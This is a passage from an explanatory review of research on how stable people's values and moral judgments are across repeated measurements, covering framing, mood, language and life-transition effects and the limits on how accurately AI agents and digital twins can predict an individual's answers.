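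Response stability is also biased upwards with few repetitions, because the researcher decides which answer is the usual one after seeing the results. Six tosses of a fair coin give exactly three heads only 31% of the time; otherwise, whichever side comes up more often will look like a preference. The table gives the average response stability expected from people who choose one patient with a fixed probability.

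| True probability of choosing the preferred patient | 6 repetitions | 10 repetitions | 20 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no preference) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Participants with three to five full sessions judged each repeated pair six to ten times. The bias is negligible for people with a clear preference, but with six repetitions it makes someone with no preference look almost the same as someone with a slight preference. Researchers can avoid the bias by measuring how often two of a person's answers to the same pair differ, because the expected value of this rate does not depend on the number of repetitions.

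Counting pairs of answers would also help separate variation between occasions from measurement error. Response stability combines repetitions within a session (about 22 minutes in the larger study) with repetitions on different days. If people contradict themselves more often between sessions than within one, the excess is not measurement error. The designs of the larger study and the second study by Boerstler and colleagues both allow this comparison.

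### Whether the underlying priorities change

The pairs that appeared only once can also provide evidence of change. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from two different sessions gave the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people.

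People therefore seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but the true gap is probably wider, because the models being compared were built from different numbers of answers. The researchers compared different people using models built from all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, but compared one person's sessions using models built from about 60 answers each. With so few answers, a model will get some of a person's weights wrong by chance, which lowers the agreement between sessions.

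Boerstler and colleagues estimated the effect of small samples by simulating participants who always followed a strict rule, such as favouring the patient who had waited longer and using the other characteristics only to break ties. The session models for these participants agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between real people's sessions would therefore appear even if those people were perfectly consistent.

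The researchers take the remaining gap, from 88.6% to 79.6%, as evidence that people change how they decide, but it could also come from random variation in close choices. The simulated participants never wavered, whereas a real person with fixed priorities sometimes picks the other patient, and each such answer slightly changes that session's model. A fairer simulation would give participants fixed weights and let them waver on close pairs as often as real people do. If their models also agreed on about 80% of pairs, random variation could explain the gap without any change in people's priorities.

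Keswani and colleagues provide a better test by looking at the time between sessions. Random variation alone would not make agreement fall as sessions get further apart. After correcting for chance agreement, they found that models from sessions further apart agreed less, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the time between sessions. This suggests some real change, but that time accounts for only about 1.4% of the variance in agreement. Some of the decline may also reflect practice, because the longest gaps include the first session, when people were still getting used to the task.

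### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by whether they were above or below the median in response stability and in how well their models for consecutive sessions agreed.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of consecutive sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on few characteristics, and increasingly on the most important one |
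| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Began with more characteristics, then relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Used many characteristics throughout, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Used many characteristics and changed the weight they gave them |

A median split puts about half of the participants in the less stable category no matter how consistent they all are, so the group sizes do not show how common instability is. Most people fall into the first or last group because the two measures correlated at 0.65. Agreement between models is a sum over consecutive sessions, so someone who completed three sessions would tend to score lower than someone who completed five, unless the researchers adjusted for this.

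The evidence that the least stable group kept changing its priorities is weaker than it appears. The total change in their weights correlated strongly with session number (0.74). But this total is a sum of squared changes, so it can only rise, and it would do so even if a person's priorities were fixed and their estimated weights varied by chance. It should also rise fastest in people with the most erratic answers, whom the researchers had put in this group.

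The trend towards simpler decisions in the first two groups is more informative, because a person's reliance on a single characteristic can go down as well as up. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have become tired and stopped reading everything, or may have worked out what mattered most to them as they went along. Whether a model should follow the earlier or the later answers depends partly on which explanation is right, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell. Asking participants for their reasons as they choose would help.

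Keswani and colleagues also found that people changed their answers more often when the two options were closer in value, according to each person's own estimated priorities. Part of this result comes from how they measured closeness. In their model, erratic answers shrink all of a person's estimated weights, which makes every pair look closer. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size, and still found the relationship.

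### Errors in predicting unstable people

To see how instability affects AI systems, Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on each participant's choices and tested them on choices left out of the training. One kind had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable, and the other had similar results. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of the pooled answers from all participants. GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models in all four groups, but its error rate differed by only 5 points between the most and least stable groups.

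A gap of this kind is unavoidable because a person's consistency limits how accurate any model of them can appear. A model that knew every participant's usual answer to every pair would still be wrong 3% of the time about someone who gives their usual answer 97% of the time, and 15% of the time about someone who gives it 85% of the time. That 12-point difference comes entirely from how consistently the two people answer. Erratic answers also make poorer training data, which widens the gap further. To find out whether the model misjudges unstable people's priorities, a researcher would have to compare its predictions with their most frequent answers to repeated pairs, preferably over many repetitions.

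Errors that grow with time are better evidence of real change, because a constant level of random variation would make a model equally inaccurate on every later day. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, errors for the least stable group rose significantly but modestly in three of four cases. According to their regression, a model trained on the first session would be about 4 percentage points less accurate for this group at the 240th later question than at the 10th. A model trained on the second session would lose only about 1 point over its 180 later questions. Participants who paid less and less attention would produce the same pattern, so the rise may not reflect a change in values.

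All these results come from lay people making imaginary decisions for a small payment, so doctors or kidney patients might be more or less stable. A transplant doctor who has applied the same criteria for years may rarely change their answer on cases that a lay person finds close, but may also see more considerations on each side because they know more. Participants who complete several sessions and pass every attention check are probably more careful than average, so the general public could be less consistent than they are. The kidney studies lasted two weeks at most, so they provide little evidence about how answers drift over longer periods.

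## What makes values and moral judgments change

Participants who changed their choice of kidney patient were often wavering between two nearly equal options, so their choice could change without an outside cause. Other changes do have an outside cause, and their effect on a value profile depends on how long that cause lasts. The wording of a question affects one answer and counts as measurement error. A bad mood may affect a whole session and counts as occasion variation. A move to another country can alter someone's priorities for years, and these lasting effects count as drift.

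Causes that last minutes or hours are easiest to study in a laboratory. Several well-known effects of such causes have shrunk or disappeared in larger studies. The effects that remain are too small, on average, to explain most of the changes seen in retest studies.

### The order and wording of questions

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the same option was described as one in which 400 people would die, 22% chose it.

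McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described moral problems in either positive or negative terms. They measured the effect with d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average d was 0.50. However, small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the average to 0.22. On a question that divides people evenly, a d of 0.22 is roughly the difference between 46% and 54% agreeing.

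The order of questions also affects moral judgments. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, discusses an experiment about a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants read about a stranger buying the car and then about a friend buying it, 88% judged lying to the friend worse. When they read about the friend first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton concludes that 22% of people would have judged differently if the order had been reversed.

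That 22% is a minimum, because the two percentages show only the net difference. As many as 46% could have changed, with 34% moving one way and 12% the other. McDonald and colleagues also object to drawing conclusions about individuals from a difference between groups. To find out how many people change, researchers have to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*.

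In the few experiments of this type that McDonald and colleagues found, d was 0.67. This d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes, so it can't be compared with the 0.50. If individual changes follow a bell curve, about three quarters of people moved in the expected direction and a quarter in the other, though some of the movement in both directions is random variation in their answers.

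Training does not seem to protect people from the effects of order and wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, found that these effects were no smaller in professional philosophers than in other people, even when the philosophers were experts on the issues.

Wording cannot explain the changed ratings in the week-apart dilemma study, because participants read the same text both times, apart from the characters' names. But a questionnaire that always describes an option in terms of deaths pushes answers in the same direction every time. The answers may then be highly repeatable without showing how the person would judge the same option if it were worded differently.

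### Disgust and tiredness

In a 2011 experiment with 57 people, those who had drunk a bitter herbal tonic judged other people's misdeeds much more harshly than those who had drunk water (d = 1.09). The misdeeds included shoplifting, taking bribes, and cooking and eating one's dead dog. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues) reports 11 repeat studies with 1,137 participants, which found little or no support for the effect. In one analysis, the bitter drink led to harsher judgments than water but not than fruit punch, so disgust doesn't convincingly explain even that difference.

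Other ways of causing disgust, such as bad smells, do not appear to work much better. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combines 50 published and unpublished results. The average effect was d = 0.11, which fell to −0.01 after correction for publication bias. Moods other than disgust could have larger effects.

Experimenters have also tried to make careful thought harder, for example by having people remember digits, answer quickly, or do a tiring task beforehand. An influential theory holds that careful thought makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined data from 14,003 participants in experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, including experiments that encouraged careful thought instead. The average effect was in the predicted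 direction but not statistically significant. It was also not significant for dilemmas such as the footbridge case, where the theory should apply best. These short laboratory tasks may not reproduce the effects of a sleepless night.

### Answering in a foreign language

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) reported in *Your Morals Depend on Language* that people were substantially more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. The researchers suggested that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to causing harm.

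Later evidence points to a small and unreliable effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, found an average effect of 0.23 on a scale nearly identical to d. The effect was 0.32 for dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, and there was no reliable effect for less direct harm. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, cites another meta-analysis in which even the effect for direct harm was below the usual threshold for a small effect.

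Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues (2022) combined 91 experiments on moral dilemmas and risky choices in *Decision-making depends on language*. Using a foreign language multiplied the odds of the less emotional answer by 1.34 on average, which would raise the share of people giving it from 50% to 57%. But results varied so much that they expected 95% of similar future studies to find a figure between 0.29 and 6.11. A figure below 1 would mean that using a foreign language makes the less emotional answer less likely.

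*Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) did not find a foreign-language effect in two preregistered studies. One study had only 64 participants, though each judged 32 versions of dilemmas. A foreign language can explain changed answers only if people switch languages between sessions.

### Whether short-lived influences explain retest changes

The size of d determines how far an influence can lower a retest correlation. Suppose that chance decides on each occasion whether a person meets one of two conditions, such as positive or negative wording, and that everyone reacts to it alike. Each answer is then shifted by d/2 up or down, which adds d²/4 to the variance. If nothing else changes between occasions, the retest correlation is

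1 / (1 + d²/4).

| Influence | d | Retest correlation if only this influence varied |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative wording, published average | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Positive or negative wording, corrected | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Bitter drink, original experiment | 1.09 | 0.77 |
| Disgust of all kinds, before correction | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Foreign language | 0.23 | 0.99 |

Ratings of a single dilemma made a week apart correlated at 0.66. A single influence would need a d of about 1.4 to lower the correlation that far, which is much larger than any average effect in the large studies. With a d of 0.22 each, it would take more than forty independent influences.

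The effects on individuals could still be larger than these averages. If a bad mood makes half of people harsher by half a standard deviation and the other half more lenient by the same amount, the average effect is zero, but the mood would still lower the retest correlation about as much as if it shifted everyone by half a standard deviation in the same direction. Only studies that test the same people repeatedly in both conditions can rule this out.

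An influence can also make people less certain without pushing them towards either answer. In *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026) asked people to answer each dilemma and then let them reconsider. In two preregistered studies, using a foreign language did not change which option people favoured overall. But in the first study, people answering in a foreign language were less sure that their first answers were right and reversed them more often. In both studies, people were more likely to reverse first answers that had felt less right. This fits the kidney results, where most changes occurred on close pairs.

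### Values in different roles

Most value questionnaires ask about a person in general, so respondents decide whether to answer as a parent, an employee or a citizen. In *Value Differentiation in Adolescence*, Ella Daniel and colleagues (2012) had 3,497 adolescents in Israel and Germany rate their values separately for family, school and country. The ratings varied more between these contexts among 17-year-olds than among 11-year-olds, and more among immigrants than among the majority population. Some of the variation between contexts may come from the method, since someone who rates the same values three times may assume that the researcher expects different answers.

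An adult's values may differ between roles in the same way. Suppose a woman rates security at 5.5 as a parent and 4.0 as an employee. If she answers a general questionnaire at home and again at the office, her score may fall even though her priorities in each role have not changed. Asking more general questions at the office would not correct this, but asking about each role separately would.

Language may also bring a role to mind. *The effects of language use on responses in English/East Asian bilingual individuals*, a dissertation, combines studies in which researchers assigned 6,693 people who spoke English and an East Asian language to do culturally relevant tasks in one of the two. The assigned language shifted their responses by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. One possible reason is that each language reminds people of the norms of the community in which they use it.

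### Seasons and the pandemic

Some influences last for months. *Do moral values change with the seasons?* (Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller, 2024) analysed ten years of answers to questions about moral foundations from more than 230,000 Americans. Support for loyalty, authority and purity was slightly higher in spring and autumn than in summer and winter, but support for care and fairness showed no consistent cycle. Different people answered in each season, so the study shows a cycle in the group's average rather than in individuals. Part of that cycle could reflect differences in who chose to answer at different times of year.

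A seasonal shift that is the same for everyone does not lower a retest correlation, and it would not show up in a panel surveyed every spring. It matters more when someone compares one person's summer score with another's autumn score, although the error would be small.

In *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (2022), Ella Daniel and colleagues used a panel of Australian adults whose values they had measured before the COVID-19 pandemic. Early in the pandemic, conservation values, which include security, became more important to these adults, and openness to change became less important. Because the pandemic affected the whole population at once, the study had no unaffected comparison group, so other events could have contributed to these changes. Only measurements taken well after the crisis can show whether such a change is drift or a long-lasting occasion effect.

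### Life transitions and growing up

People often choose a new setting because it suits the values they already have. *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi et al., 2014) reports three studies that followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three, people's values fitted their new setting from early on, so comparing police officers with other people would exaggerate how much police work changes values. The migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways, showed the clearest adjustment after the transition.

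Even a large change in values may not last. In 2013, Lönnqvist and colleagues reported that some values of people of Finnish descent shifted after they moved from Russia to Finland, then rebounded towards their earlier level. A researcher who measured these migrants only before and soon after the move would have mistaken a partly temporary shift for drift.

Values change faster in childhood and adolescence. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, combined 13 samples from six countries, totalling 7,126 children and adolescents, most of them aged 6 to 18 when the studies began. They tested the idea that people change conflicting priorities because these are hard to act on. A child's values are incoherent if, for example, the child gives top ratings to both obeying rules and making their own decisions, or rates achievement high but the neighbouring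 value of power low.

The researchers calculated how badly each child's first ratings fitted the circle of values, then measured how much the ratings changed later. Children whose first ratings fitted worse changed their ratings more. The correlations were 0.29 to 0.40 when the researchers compared each child with the typical pattern in the sample, and 0.15 to 0.20 when they used Schwartz's theoretical circle. Age made little difference to these correlations.

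Careless answers could produce the same result. A child who ticks boxes at random will have an incoherent profile the first time and a different one the second time, even if their values stay the same. The correlations were lower for trends over three or more waves (0.15 to 0.29) than for simple differences between the first two waves (0.20 to 0.40). We would expect this if random answers contributed, because one careless session affects a trend over several waves less than it affects a difference between two. But only nine of the samples had three or more waves, so differences between samples may also explain some of the gap. A stronger test would be to check whether incoherence in the first wave predicts change between the second and third.

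### Answers that people construct when asked

The influences described so far affect values that a person already has. According to the theory of constructed preferences, people often have no ready-made answer and work one out when asked, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

The theory came from experiments on gambling. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between a bet with a high chance of a small win and a bet with a low chance of a large win, and also name a price for each. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. This may be because people think mainly about the chance of winning when they choose, and mainly about the amount when they name a price.

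Moral judgments can reverse in a similar way. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants that compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they saw the two side by side. Random errors around a fixed ranking would not produce this systematic reversal.

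Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, found that making repeated choices, and having to put effort into them, made people's later preferences more stable. In 2008, On Amir and Jonathan Levav showed that this stability may depend on the options people practised with. If one option is plainly worse than another, people have an easy reason to choose the better one, and they can do so repeatedly without deciding how much each feature matters to them. Their preferences are then less stable when the set of options changes.

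The alternative to the constructed-preference theory is that each person has a fixed value and every answer is that value plus random error. Both theories can explain why someone's answers vary from day to day. If answers become more consistent with practice, that doesn't show which theory is right either, because practice could reduce the errors around a fixed value or lead people to repeat an answer they have already worked out.

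An experiment could test whether people's priorities are fixed or constructed by giving people different starting points. Half the participants in a kidney study would begin with pairs that draw attention to waiting time, and the other half with pairs that draw attention to years of life gained. Everyone would then judge the same pairs over several weeks. If priorities are fixed, the two groups' average weights should converge once the opening questions are no longer fresh. If people construct their priorities, the averages should stay different even as each person becomes more consistent. The researchers would need to assign people at random and use the same format for all the later questions, because a difference in format could by itself keep the averages apart.

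Whether people already hold a view or form one when asked may also depend on the question. Participants in the kidney studies rarely changed their answers on easy pairs, so they probably had firm views on those before the study began. People have more room to form a view while answering close pairs, where neither option is clearly better by their own standards.

### Three tests for real change

To distinguish real change from random variation, a researcher can ask whether a change lasts, whether it has a direction, and whether the person can give a reason for it. Each test can mislead when used alone.

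A change that disappears by the next session was probably error or occasion variation. Checking for this takes at least three sessions. In the third wave of the dilemma study, many changes had partly reversed. The gap between sessions also has to be longer than the influence in question lasts. A week is long enough for a bad mood to pass, but not for a pandemic to end. Even a lasting change may not come from reflection, because someone may keep repeating an answer that they first constructed by chance.

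Random errors should also fall about equally in both directions, whereas an influence that acts on many people often moves them the same way. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases twice. The first time, they rated the two cases differently in 62% of pairs. An inconsistency score, the sum of these differences on a scale from 0 to 25, fell from 5.11 to 3.68 among people who saw the cases one at a time both times, and from 5.10 to 2.98 among those who saw each pair side by side the second time.

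Random variation would have left these averages about the same, so people were revising their judgments towards consistency. The averages are better evidence than the 46% of inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent, since some of those pairs would have become consistent by chance. But both rounds took place within one short online experiment, so the improvement may not last. People can also really change without all changing in the same direction, for example if parenthood makes some more cautious and others more generous.

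The reasons people give can distinguish a change of mind from a slip, but people may also invent reasons afterwards. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Lars Hall and colleagues (2012) secretly reversed the meaning of two moral statements that people had just rated. In the follow-up discussion, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of their original rating. Someone whose values have gradually changed over twenty years may also be unable to say why.

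A person's stated reason for changing their judgment is more convincing if it correctly predicts their answers to new questions. Suppose a participant in a kidney study says they now care more about patients' children than they did last week. If that is true, they should favour parents more often in new pairs of patients, and still do so a month later. If they change only the answer they were asked to explain, they probably made up the reason to fit it.

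## A person's own consistency as the limit for a model of that person

Even a model that knows a person's values perfectly will be wrong when the person departs from their usual answer. Researchers therefore compare a model's accuracy with how often the person repeats their earlier answers. This is fairer than expecting 100% accuracy, but the rate at which people repeat their answers is usually lower than the best accuracy a model can reach.

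### The limit for a choice between two options

Suppose a person choosing between patient A and patient B picks A, their usual answer, with probability p > 1/2 each time, independently of their other choices. A model given only the question can't predict when the person will pick B, so its expected accuracy is at most p, which it reaches by always predicting A. If it predicts A with probability q instead, its expected accuracy is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is never more than p.

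If a person picks A over B with probability p, two of their answers to the same question agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both are A or both are B. For p = 0.86, roughly the figure for the contested kidney pairs, this is 0.76. A model that always predicts A is right 86% of the time about this person, who agrees with themselves only 76% of the time, because its prediction doesn't vary by chance as a second answer would. This limit differs from the precision ceiling for continuous scores, which concerns how well one day's answers can estimate a trait.

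Researchers usually know how often people agree with themselves when asked a question twice, but not p, the chance that a person gives their more common answer to a two-option question. If p is the same for every question, they can calculate it from the agreement rate a as p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. An agreement rate of 80% then limits a model's accuracy to 89%. But someone who always gives the same answer to 60% of questions and picks between the two options at random on the rest also agrees with themselves 80% of the time, and no model can predict their answers correctly more than 80% of the time. Researchers can tell these two cases apart by asking each question several times.

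A limit estimated from one set of questions may also be wrong for another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency among annotators, people who rate material used to train AI systems, depended on the combination of annotator and topic. The annotators' demographics and psychological traits hardly predicted how inconsistent they were.

### Normalized accuracy

Normalized accuracy is a model's accuracy divided by the person's agreement with themselves. A model that scores 100% predicts the person's answers as accurately as the person repeats them, but it can still get some answers wrong. The table gives the scores of four models of the person with p = 0.86.

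| Model | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 66% |
| Has a normalized accuracy of 85% | 65% | 85% |
| Picks A at random 86% of the time, as the person does | 76% | 100% |
| Always predicts the usual answer | 86% | 113% |

A model with a normalized accuracy of 85% is right 65% of the time, which is three quarters of the way from zero to the limit. But a coin toss is right 50% of the time, and the model has covered only 40% of the distance from 50% to the limit.

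Normalized accuracy also depends on how long researchers wait before asking the same questions again. If a person's agreement with their own earlier answers fell from 76% after two weeks to 70% after several years, the same model's normalized accuracy would rise from 85% to 92% even though its predictions had not improved.

Neuroscientists who predict brain recordings divide a model's score by an estimate of the best score any model could achieve, to avoid scores above 100%. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes this approach and warns that the best score is harder to estimate than it looks.

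### Agents built from interviews

The best-known use of normalized accuracy is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played games for real money, then repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The researchers gave each interview transcript to a language model and had it answer as that person. The paper's first version, which used GPT-4o, reported a normalized accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey.

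A November 2026 revision leaves out 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. With those questions removed, the GPT-4o agents built from interviews are right 65.6% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 83%. The revision mainly uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and varies the information the model is given about each person. When that information includes survey answers, the answer to be predicted is always left out.

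| Information about the person | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 35.2% | About 44% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 76% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 77% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 88% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 88% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. An open-weight model that the researchers also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2% accuracy. The main text of the revision now reports raw accuracy next to the 79.5%, instead of normalized accuracy. This makes it easier to see that a model given only someone's age, race, gender, ideology and party is wrong on about four questions in ten, although its normalized accuracy is 77%.

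The true limit on these questions is probably above 79.5%. If a person gives the possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two of their answers agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …. The limit is the largest of the individual probabilities, and the sum always lies between the square of the limit and the limit itself. Since people's answers agreed 79.5% of the time, the limit is between 79.5% and 89%, and even the best model is 4 to 14 percentage points below it. This calculation assumes that people's second answers didn't depend on their first. If many people remembered and repeated their first answers, the limit could be lower.

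The agents did much worse on the games, in which participants decided how much money to share with strangers or contribute to a group. Averaged over five games, people's choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44, so a perfect model of their usual choices could reach a correlation of √0.44, or 0.66. The choices of agents built from interviews correlated at only 0.11 with those of the people they represented, so people's inconsistency explains little of the failure. None of the agents using Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat a prediction that everyone would make the average choice. A long interview therefore does little to help a model predict how generous someone will be with their money.

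### Digital twins and the average answer

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that reads a long record of a person's earlier answers and then answers as that person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building and testing such twins. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three waves, covering personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on judgment. A fourth wave repeated 88 of the questions. Each twin, which used GPT-4.1-mini, read one person's answers to the other questions and predicted that person's first answers to the 88.

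Toubia and colleagues scored yes-or-no questions by whether the two answers matched, and ratings by how close the two answers were relative to the length of the scale. Averaged over 17 tasks, people's retest accuracy was 81.7%, the digital twins' accuracy was 71.7%, and random guessing scored 59.2%. The twins reached about 88% of retest accuracy, but random guessing reached 72%.

A model could also predict a person's ratings more accurately than the person's own retest does. If the ratings scatter around the person's usual level in a bell curve, two ratings are on average √2 times as far apart as one rating is from the usual level. If all 17 tasks worked this way, the average retest error of 18.3 points would imply a limit of about 87% on a model's accuracy.

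A model can also score well on this measure without using any information about the individual. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed the dataset and compared the twins with a simple method that makes the same prediction for everyone, the average of other people's answers to each question. In their reconstruction of the original test, this average reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins.

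To measure how well the twins predicted differences between individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average answer from every person's answer. About 61% of the remaining variance was stable between the two occasions, which is the most a model could explain without information about the particular occasion. The twins explained 5.3%. Most of the stable variance was specific to the question, as when someone dislikes one policy but not others. People's own earlier answers accounted for 58% of this question-specific part, and the twins for about 10%.

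Missing information does not fully explain the twins' poor results. An ordinary regression that used the same records, and was trained on other participants' answers to each question, explained 15.4% of the variance. The regression had an advantage because the twins were given nobody's answers to those questions, but the records evidently contained more information about individuals than the language model used.

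*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins of the same participants in 19 new studies and found similar problems. According to Ahn and colleagues, the correlation between predictions and answers across people averaged about 0.20. Nobody repeated the new questions, so the limit on predicting the answers is unknown. If the answers were as stable as those to the repeated questions, a perfect model could reach a correlation of about √0.61, or 0.78.

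Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* The digital twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differed from the average. Researchers who checked only averages would miss this, because randomly swapping predictions among participants leaves every average unchanged. Newer models and richer profiles improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers researchers needed.

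### Moral and political questions

Models distinguish people much better on moral and political attitudes when they have already seen related answers. Ten of the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 asked whether participants supported particular policies. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins captured about 24% of the stable, question-specific differences between people on these questions, compared with under 1% on 29 questions from other tasks. The twins' records included party and ideology, which help a lot in predicting someone's view of a policy but little in predicting how they will respond to a probability puzzle.

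Park and colleagues report still better results with Claude Opus 5.5. When the model had both the interview and the other survey answers, its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.64 on questions with ordered options and at 0.76 on yes-or-no questions. People's own retest correlations were 0.76 and 0.88. These figures estimate correlations between the attitudes behind the answers, so they are higher than ordinary correlations and aren't directly comparable with those for the twins.

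The model is newer than the one used for the twins, but the information it had was also more closely related to the questions. When predicting someone's view of sex between teenagers, for example, the model had their view of sex before marriage. A stored profile should likewise predict a person's answers best on issues close to those it covers, so a good score on those issues is weak evidence that it will work on an unfamiliar moral problem.

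A model can distinguish people well and still predict their answers wrongly. About 45% of participants in Twin-2K-500 supported more deportations, but 74% of their twins opposed them. A shift that affects all the twins alike does not change the measure of question-specific differences. Such a shift matters greatly if software acts on the predicted answers, because the software would take the side that many people oppose.

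Predictions of individual value judgments about AI are harder to assess because researchers seldom ask the same person twice. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested whether language models could predict an evaluator's judgments of harmlessness and helpfulness from up to eight examples of that person's judgments. The models were right 49% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness. Always predicting the evaluator's most common label was right 50% and 46% of the time, respectively. The majority label among three evaluators matched the individual's in 80% and 77% of cases, but these figures are inflated because the individual was one of the three. Without a retest, we can't tell how much of the models' error comes from the evaluators' own inconsistency.

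### Knowing what kind of day it is

The limit p applies to a model given only the question. A model also given information about the person's situation or mood can exceed it. Suppose the person always chooses A on four days out of five, but on the fifth, when they are worried about a relative, chooses A only 30% of the time. Overall they choose A 86% of the time, as before. A model that predicts B on the worried days and A on the others is right 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94% of the time.

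Park and colleagues' data suggest that agents predict a person's answers better when their information comes from the same occasion as those answers. The agents used interviews and survey answers from the first wave, and the main results compare their predictions with other answers from that wave. When the researchers compared the predictions with answers from two weeks later instead, accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for agents with both interview and survey answers, 1.6 points for those with survey answers alone and 0.9 points for those with the interview alone. It fell by only 0.1 points for agents with only demographic facts.

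A more likely explanation than carelessness the second time is that the interviews and survey answers reflected the person's state at the time as well as their lasting views. Carelessness should have made the demographic agents less accurate too. The agents were still less accurate than people's own retest, so the results do not show that a model can beat the limit in practice. The comparison was also slightly too favourable to the agents, because people had to match their own answers across two weeks and the agents did not. When the later answers are used, the best agents not trained on other participants' answers reach about 89% of people's own consistency instead of 92%.

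### Usual answers and considered views

A model that always predicts a person's usual answer may still not predict what they would think after reflection, because people can also answer consistently out of habit or because the question's wording is slanted.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) counts a label as an error if the person who gave it no longer finds their reasoning sensible. Annotators labelled examples, explained their labels, and later reviewed both. This standard differs from consistency, because someone could give the same label every time and still reject it on review, or switch between two labels and find good reasons for both. But each annotator reviewed their work only once, and a person's opinion of their own reasoning may also change from day to day.

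The two standards can favour different models. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% refused, but only 4% of the twins did, so the twins were wrong about many people's answers. Some who refused might accept the vaccine after comparing the risks, while others might still refuse because they object more to a death caused by the treatment than to one caused by the disease. A retest would not separate these groups, since both could give the same answer twice. Researchers would have to present the arguments on each side and then ask again.

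## How much error in a value profile is acceptable

How much error is acceptable depends on how the value profile will be used. A researcher comparing how much two countries value security can accept errors that would be far too large for software choosing one person's pension. For schools that score teachers by having raters watch lessons, *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough* (Hill, Charalambous and Kraft, 2012) recommends deciding first how the scores will be used, then finding the cheapest combination of lessons and raters that is reliable enough. For a value profile, the equivalent choice is how many days to measure on and how many questions to ask.

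### Where 0.70 and 0.90 come from

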